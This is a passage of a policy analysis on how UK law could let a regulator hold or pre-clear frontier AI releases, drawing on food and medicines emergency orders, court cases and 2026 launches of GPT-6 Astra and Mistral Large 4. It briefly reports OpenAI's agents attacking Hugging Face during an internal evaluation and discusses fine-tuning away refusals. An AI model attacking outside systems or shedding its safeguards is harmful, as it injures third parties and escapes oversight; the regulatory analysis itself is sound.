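The Countess of Mar, a member of the House of Lords, asked how a single illness a month earlier could be an emergency. She said nobody else had reported illness from the same batches, and tests had found no contamination in other samples of Duckett's cheese. Baroness Jay replied for the government that E. coli O157 causes such severe illness that its possible presence in the cheese was itself an imminent risk (Hansard, July 1998). On this approach, ministers can act with less certainty that harm will occur when the possible harm is more serious.

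The order also affected other businesses. James Aldridge ran the Eastside Cheese Company in Surrey, which bought much of its cheese from Duckett's and processed it for a specialist market. He could no longer sell that cheese. According to Hansard, one MP told the Commons in June that such measures left individual businesses "destroyed overnight".

Eastside challenged the order, and the High Court quashed it later that year. The court found the order disproportionate because local officers had adequate powers to seize suspect food under section 9 of the same Act. Unlike section 13, section 9 provides for compensation if a seizure turns out to be unjustified.

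In July 1999 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that courts should be slow to interfere when a responsible decision-maker has acted on complex scientific evidence about public health. Under section 9, officers have to find and seize the cheese in each area, so one slow council could leave some of it on sale, whereas a section 13 order applies to every seller at once. As in the LetterOne case, a milder measure didn't make the stronger one disproportionate unless the milder one would have dealt with the risk equally well.

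Ministers also didn't have to choose the power that came with compensation. A health minister confirmed in 2001 that Aldridge was not entitled to any, and said that without the appeal it would have been unclear when ministers could make emergency orders (Hansard (2001)). Companies that had built products on a delayed AI model could be in a similar position to Aldridge, because they would lose business over a suspicion about somebody else's product. The case is a less certain guide on compensation than on urgency, because the court decided it before the Human Rights Act came into force.

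Some MPs were also concerned that ministers could ban the cheese without going to court, as a question in Hansard's *Food Safety (Cheese)* shows. When a council officer urgently closes a food business under the 1990 Act, the closure lapses unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court within three days. Section 13 has no equivalent safeguard. An AI law could include one by letting a regulator stop a launch on its own authority but requiring it to justify the order to a judge within days.

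### TransActual and the ban on puberty blockers

Puberty blockers are drugs that delay the physical changes of puberty. The MHRA has licensed them for conditions such as prostate cancer and unusually early puberty, but not for gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex assigned at birth. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs for gender dysphoria, because the law lets doctors prescribe a licensed medicine for other purposes.

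In April 2024 Dr Hilary Cass completed a review of children's gender services for NHS England. The University of York carried out a systematic review for her, which found that puberty blockers suppressed puberty but compromised bone density. It did not show that they improved gender dysphoria, and it found too little evidence to judge their effects on mental health, brain development or fertility. Cass recommended that under-18s with gender dysphoria should receive the drugs only as part of research.

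NHS England had already stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers. But UK pharmacists could still legally dispense prescriptions from doctors registered in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, once they had checked that a prescription was valid and clinically appropriate. UK regulators had no authority over those doctors. GenderGP, an online service registered in Singapore, planned to keep prescribing. According to Mrs Justice Lang's judgment in *R(TransActual CIC and Anor) v SSHSC and Anor* (2024), officials reasoned that the Cass Review justified a ban, and that it had to be immediate because of the risk from prescribers who would ignore the review.

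Ministers used section 62 of the Medicines Act 1968, which lets them prohibit the supply of a medicine when necessary in the interests of safety. They normally have to consult the people affected and take advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, which takes five to six months. They can skip both if it is "essential" to act immediately to avoid serious danger to health, but the order then lasts at most three months.

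The order ran from 3 June to 2 September 2024. It stopped pharmacies in Great Britain from supplying the drugs to under-18s on new overseas prescriptions, and largely stopped new private treatment for gender dysphoria in the UK. Patients already taking the drugs could continue if a UK doctor would prescribe them.

Officials had first advised waiting four weeks before the order took effect, because up to 80,000 NHS patients used the drugs for other reasons and pharmacies needed time to update their computer systems. They changed their advice because patients might rush to start treatment before the deadline. Advance notice of a hold on an AI model would create a more serious version of this problem, since a developer given a week's notice could publish the model's weights the next day.

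### The argument about consultation

TransActual, an organisation for transgender people, challenged the order together with a 15-year-old who had been about to get her first prescription. They accepted that ministers could lawfully have made the order after a proper consultation, but argued that there was no emergency and that, even if there was, ministers had consulted unfairly. Officials had spoken to regulators and doctors' organisations but not to patient groups, and TransActual received no reply when it asked to take part. The claimants also argued that leaving them out breached the right to respect for private life.

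Lang heard the case on 12 July and rejected all three arguments on 29 July, five weeks before the order was due to expire. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2024) describes the Cass Review as "powerful scientific evidence" that carried added weight because NHS England and professional bodies had acted on it. The court found it rational to think that children could come to serious harm during a consultation of five or six months. Parliament had exempted emergency orders from the duty to consult, and officials' limited discussions did not create one. JURIST's *UK High Court rules ban on puberty blockers is lawful* (2024) quotes the court as leaving such questions to "the judgment of the Ministers" when the science is uncertain.

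TransActual's *Statement on ruling in puberty blocker case* (2024) complained that ministers had decided on an emergency ban before looking for a justification. The judgment's chronology partly supports this. Before officials had settled on a legal power, the health secretary told them that speed was essential, and one official pointed out that they needed something new to justify acting immediately. But the Cass Review was new, and wanting to act quickly on it did not make the order unlawful.

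By not consulting, ministers still missed a problem that TransActual could have warned them about in May. The claimants gave evidence that hardly any GPs would take over prescriptions for existing patients, although the order allowed them to. Some young people described a severe decline in their mental health. Lang found that the health service and the government needed to do more for this group before making another order. A regulator that stopped an AI launch without hearing from the developer could likewise miss something important, such as a safeguard its testers hadn't seen. It should at least hear from the developer within days of the order.

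Ministers extended the restrictions twice, so they lasted almost seven months, until the end of 2024. After a consultation and advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, an indefinite order replaced them on 1 January 2025, with a review planned for 2027. The three-month limit forced ministers to reconsider regularly but, unlike the FCA's 12-month limit on temporary product rules, didn't cap the total length of the ban.

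Courts can be much stricter when ministers use an ordinary power and have to consult. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, Ex parte United States Tobacco* (1990), the Divisional Court quashed a ban on oral snuff under the 1987 Act because ministers hadn't shown the manufacturer the expert advice they had received about the health risks. The company had earlier opened a UK factory under an agreement with the government. A developer could make the same complaint if a regulator consulted it about a long hold but withheld AISI's test results.

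### How much evidence an urgent hold would need

The powers differ in what officials must show before they act and in how long the restriction can last.

| Power | What officials need | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension notice, 1987 Act | Reasonable suspicion that goods break a safety provision | Six months |
| Suspension notice, 2005 Regulations | Reasonable suspicion that a product breaks the Regulations | The time needed for safety checks |
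| Emergency control order, Food Safety Act 1990 | Apparent risk, or possible risk, of imminent injury to health | No fixed limit |
| Emergency order, Medicines Act 1968 | An immediate ban is essential to avoid serious danger to health | Three months, renewable |

None of these legal tests requires proof that the product has injured anyone, but in both court cases ministers had evidence from people who had used it. In one case a boy had fallen ill, and in the other researchers had studied children who took puberty blockers. An unreleased model has not harmed any customers, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on pre-release tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but the attack is only weak evidence of what customers would do with the model afterwards.

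The uncertainty about an AI model would also be different. Doctors knew what E. coli O157 does to people, and the main question was whether more of the cheese contained it. AI testers might be confident that a model can break into a simulated network but not know whether it would succeed against a well-defended real one. They might also disagree about how many users could get past the model's safeguards, or how much it would add to existing hacking tools.

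The courts' deference on scientific questions would help a regulator here, but probably less than it helped ministers in TransActual. Several health bodies had acted on the Cass Review before ministers made that order, whereas test results on an unreleased model are usually confidential, so few outsiders could have checked them. The regulator would have a stronger case if a second team had reproduced the most important results.

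A regulator might not always need to show that a model was dangerous. In a case summarised by Brick Court Chambers, the British Standards Institution decided to suspend a defibrillator's certificate because the manufacturer hadn't provided enough evidence that the device was safe and effective. The High Court ordered it to keep the certificate in force until trial, but the Court of Appeal overturned that order. If developers had to file a safety assessment before launch, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes, a regulator could stop a release because the assessment was inadequate. An inadequate assessment would be easier to prove in a few days than a danger to the public.

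In one respect, an urgent hold would be easier to justify than the ban on puberty blockers. Nobody outside the developer and its testers relies on a model before its launch, so a hold wouldn't interrupt anything comparable to a patient's treatment. People would wait longer for the new model's benefits, but most could keep using an older one.

A test based on "imminent" injury, like the one in the Food Safety Act, would not suit open-weight models well. Someone might take months to remove a published model's safeguards and use it in an attack, so the injury might not be imminent on launch day, even though the regulator would have no later chance to prevent it. For open-weight releases, the test should be whether the regulator reasonably suspects a risk of serious harm that it could not prevent after publication.

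## Approval for every model or a power to stop some

The five UK regimes differ in who has to act first, who has to prove what, and what happens if officials do nothing.

| Regime | Who must act first | Burden of proof | If the authority stays silent | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | The CMA, by making an order | The CMA, which needs only a reasonable suspicion that two businesses are combining | The companies can complete and integrate | Fine |
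| National security screening (17 areas) | The buyer, by notifying | The minister, who must find a risk to block the deal | The purchase stays unapproved | Void, and either criminal or fined |
| Medicines | The company, by applying | The company | The medicine stays off the market | Criminal |
| Financial services (new firms) | The firm, by applying | The firm | The firm stays unauthorised | Criminal, with most contracts unenforceable |
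| Suspect products | Officials, by serving a notice or making an order | Officials, who usually need only a reasonable suspicion | Sales continue | Criminal |

National security screening is unusual because the buyer has to wait for a decision, but the minister must clear the purchase unless there is enough evidence of a risk. Pre-clearance for AI could work the same way. Parliament could bar every frontier release until the regulator had replied, but require the regulator to approve each one unless it found a specific danger.

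### Arguments for approving every model

Pre-clearance requires developers to apply before launch, so the regulator hears in advance about models the law covers, whereas officials with a standstill power might first hear of a model from the developer's announcement. But a developer that thinks its model falls just below the law's threshold won't apply, and a rushed assessor can approve a dangerous model.

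Pre-clearance also treats developers more equally, because they all wait. With a discretionary power to stop launches, a government could single out a company it dislikes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That was a procurement dispute, but a regulator could have similar motives for stopping a launch or refusing approval, so pre-clearance reduces this risk only if the law sets clear grounds for refusal.

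Equal rules can also affect developers unequally. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for developers with "armies of lawyers" let those developers shape the rules and shut out newcomers. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, quotes him attacking a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. His objection applies more strongly to pre-clearance than to a standstill power, because every applicant for clearance needs lawyers.

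The other main argument is that the developer should have to produce the evidence. But the developer would probably also pay for it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they keep getting work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel convened by California's governor suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. A UK regulator could also assign the auditors and still charge the developer for their work.

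### Arguments for a standstill power

A standstill power delays fewer models than a requirement to approve every one. If the regulator chose as selectively as the Investment Security Unit, which calls in fewer than one in 20 of the deals it reviews, most developers would never receive an order. However, a developer can plan around an approval wait it knows about months ahead. A standstill order a week before launch may cost it more per day, because it has already booked computing capacity and promised the model to customers.

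A regulator also needs fewer staff to examine a few models than to examine them all, which matters because UK regulators already say they are short of money. In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. Her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut, and much of regulators' enforcement was reactive (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026)).

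But understaffing is a problem under a standstill power too. Pre-clearance with too few staff produces a queue, and developers complain until somebody deals with it. With a standstill power, an understaffed regulator lets developers release dangerous models that nobody has examined, and this may go unnoticed until one causes harm. A government that expects to underfund its regulator should probably worry more about unexamined releases than about queues, at least for models that can't be withdrawn.

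Finally, officials can justify a standstill order with evidence about one model, whereas pre-clearance also delays developers who have given no cause for concern. But to issue an order, officials have to accuse a particular company, perhaps days before a launch that ministers have welcomed. It is easier to tell a pre-clearance applicant that its file isn't ready. A regulator with a discretionary power might therefore use it too rarely, even when it had good evidence.

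At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to pharmaceuticals and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. That is a good argument for an AI regulator, but it doesn't settle whether the regulator should approve every model. The regulators giving evidence preferred better coordination between existing bodies, because AI is a general-purpose technology and each body knows its own field. This makes sense for a recruitment tool or a medical chatbot, but works less well for a model that can break into computer networks in any sector.

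### When a wait is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model is unacceptably dangerous | 1% |
| Chance that a review detects the danger, if there is one | 50% |
| Harm avoided by stopping a dangerous release | £20 billion |
| Cost of each week's delay to the developer and its customers | £10 million |

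The expected benefit of the review is the product of the first three numbers: 1% × 50% × £20 billion = £100 million. Delay costs £10 million a week, so the review breaks even at ten weeks. An eight-week review would cost £80 million and leave an expected gain of £20 million, while a 12-week review would have an expected loss of £20 million.

These figures suit an open-weight release, where nobody can limit the harm by withdrawing the model. Suppose instead that the developer offers the model as a closed service, and would notice the danger and shut it down in time to prevent 80% of the harm. Stopping the launch then avoids only the remaining £4 billion of harm, so the expected benefit falls to £20 million and the break-even point to two weeks. On these numbers, the same model justifies a wait five times as long if its release is irreversible.

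Reviews also stop some harmless models. If the regulator wrongly held 5% of them for a further 26 weeks, the expected cost would be about £13 million per model reviewed. The break-even point would drop from ten weeks to a little under nine for the open-weight release, and from two weeks to about five days for the closed one. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to holding closed models than open-weight ones.

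The result depends heavily on the numbers people disagree about most. If the chance of serious danger is one in a thousand, the break-even point falls from ten weeks to one. The size of the harm matters just as much. California law treats an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in theft or property damage, Jefferson Public Radio reports. With a harm of $1 billion (roughly £750 million), the review of an open-weight model would justify less than three days' delay. Anyone who supports a wait of several months has to believe that much larger disasters are possible or that dangerous models are fairly common.

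The weekly cost of a delay is easier to estimate, but developers would have reason to exaggerate it. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called his company's six-week delay to training its next model "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of that cost is business lost to rivals, and some of it is a gain to them rather than a loss to the country, so a regulator shouldn't count all of it.

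### Notice, a short wait and call-in

The two approaches can be combined. A developer would have to notify the regulator before releasing a frontier model, then wait a short fixed period, perhaps ten working days. After that it could release the model unless the regulator had called it in for a full review, which would extend the wait. Large digital firms already face a similar wait before completing certain acquisitions.

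A measure proposed for the California ballot in 2026 had a similar structure. It would have required companies above a certain size to notify a new seven-member commission before expanding their AI systems' capabilities, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office explains that the commission could have delayed an expansion only "in limited circumstances", on a timetable set out in the measure. The commission could separately have made emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

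Amodei's speed limit is also an automatic wait, but it covers a developer's internal use of a model, not its release. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The invented numbers can also be used to compare this hybrid with full pre-clearance. Suppose there are 20 frontier releases a year. Under pre-clearance, all 20 wait eight weeks for a full review. Under the hybrid, all 20 wait two weeks, and the regulator then calls in four for another eight weeks. Suppose also that the regulator calls in 80% of the dangerous models. This example leaves out false alarms.

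| Yearly total | Pre-clearance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | £1.6 billion | £720 million |
| Harm avoided if every release is open-weight | £2 billion | £1.6 billion |
| Harm avoided if every release is closed | £400 million | £320 million |

The hybrid does better than pre-clearance for both open-weight and closed releases. With open-weight releases it gains £880 million a year, compared with £400 million for pre-clearance. With closed releases it loses £400 million, compared with £1.2 billion for pre-clearance. The hybrid would break even for closed releases if developers filed their notices at least two weeks before they were ready to launch.

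The hybrid's advantage depends on the regulator calling in the right models. If the regulator called in fewer than about 56% of the dangerous ones, pre-clearance would be better for open-weight releases. For closed releases, the hybrid would lose less money than pre-clearance however badly the regulator chose. After only two weeks, the regulator could quite possibly call in fewer than 56% unless testers have had access during development.

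A bill could deal with this by letting a closed model launch after the two weeks even if the regulator had not answered, but making an open-weight model wait for an answer. The regulator would then face deadline pressure mainly over closed models, where it could still correct a mistake after launch.

The hybrid also needs a clear rule about when developers must notify. If the threshold is vague, cautious developers will report minor updates and less cautious ones will report nothing. A duty to report only new models and major increases in capability would keep the number of notices manageable, but someone would have to define "major", and developers could avoid the duty by splitting a large increase into several small ones.

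### Frontier AI rules abroad

The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice of some models and lets the European Commission intervene, but developers don't have to wait for a reply before release. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model, or of knowing that it will. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Failing to comply can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A trigger based on computing power gives early warning because the developer reaches it during training, but computing power is a poor guide to what the model can do. A recall also can't retrieve weights that have been published.

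New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. California's existing law, SB 53, also requires developers to report safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the California Legislature.

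US federal testing is voluntary. Tom's Hardware reports that by May 2026 all five major US developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to the models most capable in cyber operations for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

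The US government finalised the detailed framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for coverage and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. A secret threshold would be a worse problem in a compulsory scheme, because a developer could break the law without being able to find out where the threshold was. Some details of hacking tests may have to stay secret, but a UK law could still set out the general criteria and let an independent body check how officials apply them.

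The testing centre shows how fragile voluntary arrangements can be. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had informally asked the centre's officials to report to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a UK regulator depended on AISI's test results, similar interference could affect every decision it made. A statutory duty to publish reasons would make such interference harder to hide.

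Three bills in Congress would go further, and they differ from one another in the same way as the UK proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would know about a model long before its launch and would need a formal notice less. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. A UK bill could be phased in the same way, because a regulator can use an emergency power before it has hired enough people to run an approval system.

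None of these bills is close to becoming law. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives.

California's November 2026 recommendations would give state officials an emergency power to order a developer to halt a model, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control over it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the immediate danger passed (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill requiring safety testing,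 now supports this power, but the legislature would have to enact it.

The Californian threshold suits a model that is already running and has started to cause problems. Like the Food Safety Act's test of imminent injury, it would seldom justify stopping an open-weight release. The recommendations partly make up for this by requiring independent testing during training and development as well as deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). But testing alone wouldn't make a developer delay a release if the developer disagreed with the results.

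Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce both duties, which would produce the evidence needed to hold a release without requiring approval for every one. A parliamentary committee later recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to developers' systems, and suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). In the UK, tests by a partner institute could likewise make much of a ten-day screening period unnecessary.

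The Australian committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of information the companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. A UK notice duty could include a similar protection, because a developer that expects a fine for admitting a failed test has a reason to leave it out of the notice. The regulator would still need to be able to delay the model based on that admission.

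## Which act the law would forbid

A law that makes developers wait before release must define "release". In September 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to selected organisations, then to paying subscribers, then to customers of another company's cloud service, without publishing its weights. Lawyers could argue that any of those dates was the release date. The definition affects how much warning a regulator gets. For an open-weight model, it can also determine whether the wait applies to publishing the weights.

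### From internal use to published weights

Developers usually open up a model in stages, and the risk changes at each one.

| Stage | Risk that begins there | Can the developer undo it? | What a hold would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model acts beyond its instructions, or someone steals the weights | It can stop the model, but not reverse an attack or a theft | Time to secure the test environment |
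| Outside testers | Leaks, or a test that goes wrong on someone else's computers | Mostly | Little, and the regulator would lose evidence |
| Selected customers | Misuse or accidents in real work | It can withdraw access | Time to check the vetting and monitoring |
| General access through an app or programming interface (API) | Strangers look for ways past the safeguards | It can withdraw access, but some harm will be done | Time to improve safeguards and fix vulnerable software |
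| Publication of weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor use | No | The last chance to prevent misuse at source |

Outside testers may get a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. Before publishing its Large 4 model in October 2026, the French developer Mistral planned to give security experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. A law that treated all outside access as release would block these testers' access first.

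### The wording of existing laws

In the product law that Britain inherited from the EU, a company "makes available" a product when it supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, even for free. The first time a product is made available is called "placing on the market". The EU AI Act applies both terms to general-purpose models, and according to its recitals, a developer can place a model on the market through an API or a download. The Act mostly does not regulate research and testing before a model is placed on the market.

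A ban on placing a product on the market covers only the first supply of each item. Each phone charger that leaves a factory counts separately, so officials who act late can still stop the next batch. An AI model isn't produced in batches, so once the developer has supplied it to one customer, the ban can't stop the developer from supplying it to others.

California's SB 53 avoids this problem. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer that already sells access to a model therefore deploys it again by publishing the weights. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the developer's own use. Large developers must still send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

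The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 went further by counting a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except where that use was necessary for purposes such as training and evaluation. For example, an AI company would have deployed an unreleased model if its accountants had used the model for payroll. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

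A ban on completing a merger is easier to draft, because completion is usually a single legal act with a date on the documents. The date on which Facebook completed its purchase of Giphy, for example, was not in dispute. A model's launch has no equivalent act, so drafters who copied the ban would still have to decide which act to forbid, which is the hardest part of the drafting.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

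On 7 August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations.

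OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said a launch would follow soon. On 3 September, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business and Pro customers began to get access on 4 September (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On 8 September, Amazon's cloud division made the model generally available to its customers (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

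| Date in 2026 | Step | Wording that would first apply |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 August | Development and testing inside OpenAI | New York's 2025 "deploy", if staff also used Astra for ordinary work |
| Before launch | AISI tests the model | None of these, because the purpose is evaluation |
| 3 September | Selected organisations get access | California's "deploy", and the EU's "placing on the market" if any of them is in the EU |
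| From 4 September | Paying subscribers get access | A ban on "public release" |
| 8 September | AWS customers get general access | "Making available" by a second company |

A regulator that first heard of Astra from the 1 September announcement would have had two days to stop the launch. If OpenAI had been required to report its early August conclusion, the regulator would have had almost four weeks. The timing of the notice therefore matters much more for Astra than whether "release" means access for the first customer or for the first ordinary subscriber, which were a day apart. OpenAI published both warnings voluntarily, and another developer might not have published either.

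A ban on "public release" would also lead to arguments about who counts as the public. Free users still had no access to GPT-6 Astra when Engadget described its rollout in *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. A developer shouldn't be able to claim that a model is unreleased because only paying customers can use it.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer networks. The model is the same for all users but the limits on it differ, so it is unclear exactly what OpenAI released that day. If a law applied only to the first supply of a model, the regulator could review the restricted version but would have no say when OpenAI gave more people access to the more dangerous one.

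### Mistral Large 4, October 2026

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October. It monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would be published after security tests were complete. They appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October (news.at's *Mistral Large 4*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access" (CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*).

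Suppose that UK law had required a wait of ten working days before a model was first supplied, and that the law had covered Large 4. Mistral would have had to delay its preview, even though it could have ended the preview at any time by switching off its servers. It could then have published the weights, which is irreversible, without a further wait. California's wording would treat both the preview and the publication of the weights as deployments, if the model were large enough for the law to cover.

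Large 4 also changed between the two dates. Mistral trained it for another three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing computer commands, rose from 28% to 41% (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). Anyone who tested the preview in its first week therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published.

For open weights, a regulator could simply approve a file with a particular cryptographic hash, and the developer would be allowed to publish only that file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file does. Testers would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version, so the developer would have to stop training it some time before publication.

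Even so, Mistral's approach was better than publishing on the first day. It gave the company three weeks of supervised use, and CNA reports that testing with governments and corporate users led to improvements.

### Changes to a model already in use

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for reassessment after a material change. This is hard to apply because developers change their systems constantly and most changes don't matter.

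The amount of change is a poor guide to risk when a model is fine-tuned, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better discharge letters, while a criminal could use no more computing power to train away the model's refusals. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold sensibly exempts the hospital, but it would also exempt the criminal. When customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, the law could make the developer check that the safeguards still work, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model.

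A developer can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it. OpenAI describes Astra's hacking ability as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". An agent harness is software that gives a model such tools and lets it work through a long task by itself. Subscribers on the $20 Plus plan first got Astra in Work and Codex, which carry out tasks for the user, rather than in the ordinary chat window (Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*). Another developer might release a model in a chat window first and connect it to a harness a month later. A law that covered only new weights would not apply to the second launch, which is the riskier one.

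Removing a safeguard should count as a material change if the regulator relied on it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said it expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, so it was likely to loosen them somewhat. If a regulator let a model launch because it refused nine in ten such requests, a change that cut this to six in ten should require a new notice. Developers should be free to tighten safeguards immediately.

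In a silent update, the developer changes the model but keeps the product name, and customers may not notice. A duty to report big jumps in capability would catch some of these updates, but only if the law measured each jump from the last version the regulator reviewed. Suppose a developer must report any gain of at least ten percentage points on a particular test, and its model improves from 28% to 41%, as Large 4 did, in three updates that take it to 32%, 37% and 41%. No single update gains more than five points. But if the regulator last reviewed the 28% version, the third update brings the total gain to 13 points, which the developer must report. AISI could also retest closed models without warning, to check that developers were keeping honest records.

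### American developers and foreign downloads

UK courts presume that an Act doesn't apply to conduct abroad unless Parliament has shown that it should. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its statutory power to demand documents held abroad by KBR, Inc, an American company that did no business of its own in the UK. An AI bill would therefore need to say plainly that it covers a developer serving UK users from servers in the United States.

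The law could use wording similar to that of the Online Safety Act 2023. That Act can cover an online service run from anywhere if the service has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK, or can be used in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. With similar wording, the law would cover ChatGPT wherever OpenAI kept its servers. It should also bind distributors, because an order addressed only to OpenAI might not stop a cloud company that already had the model from selling access to it.

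Enforcing such a law abroad can be difficult, though. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service, and an AI regulator could have a similar power over chatbots.

It is harder to decide what a foreign developer should be forbidden to do. If the regulator could only keep a model from UK users, a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, while the hospital's own security team would have no access to it. A worldwide ban on the launch would address this, but the US government would almost certainly object, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce it. For risks that cross borders, a UK hold on an American closed model would therefore mainly serve to put pressure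 on the developer. The developer might improve its safeguards everywhere to avoid missing the UK market. It might also launch elsewhere first, as Meta did when it opened its social network Threads in the US and UK in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December.

Parliament could do more about a model developed in Britain, including forbidding the developer to publish the weights anywhere. Google DeepMind, based in London, would then face stricter rules than its American competitors and might move the work abroad.

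Weights published abroad are the hardest case. When Mistral put Large 4 on Hugging Face, people in Britain could download it immediately. A UK regulator might persuade the site to block British visitors, but those visitors could disguise their location or find a copy elsewhere. Lautier says another group, Unsloth, was already offering compressed versions. Making the download a crime would mostly affect law-abiding people, including the security teams Mistral says it built the model for.

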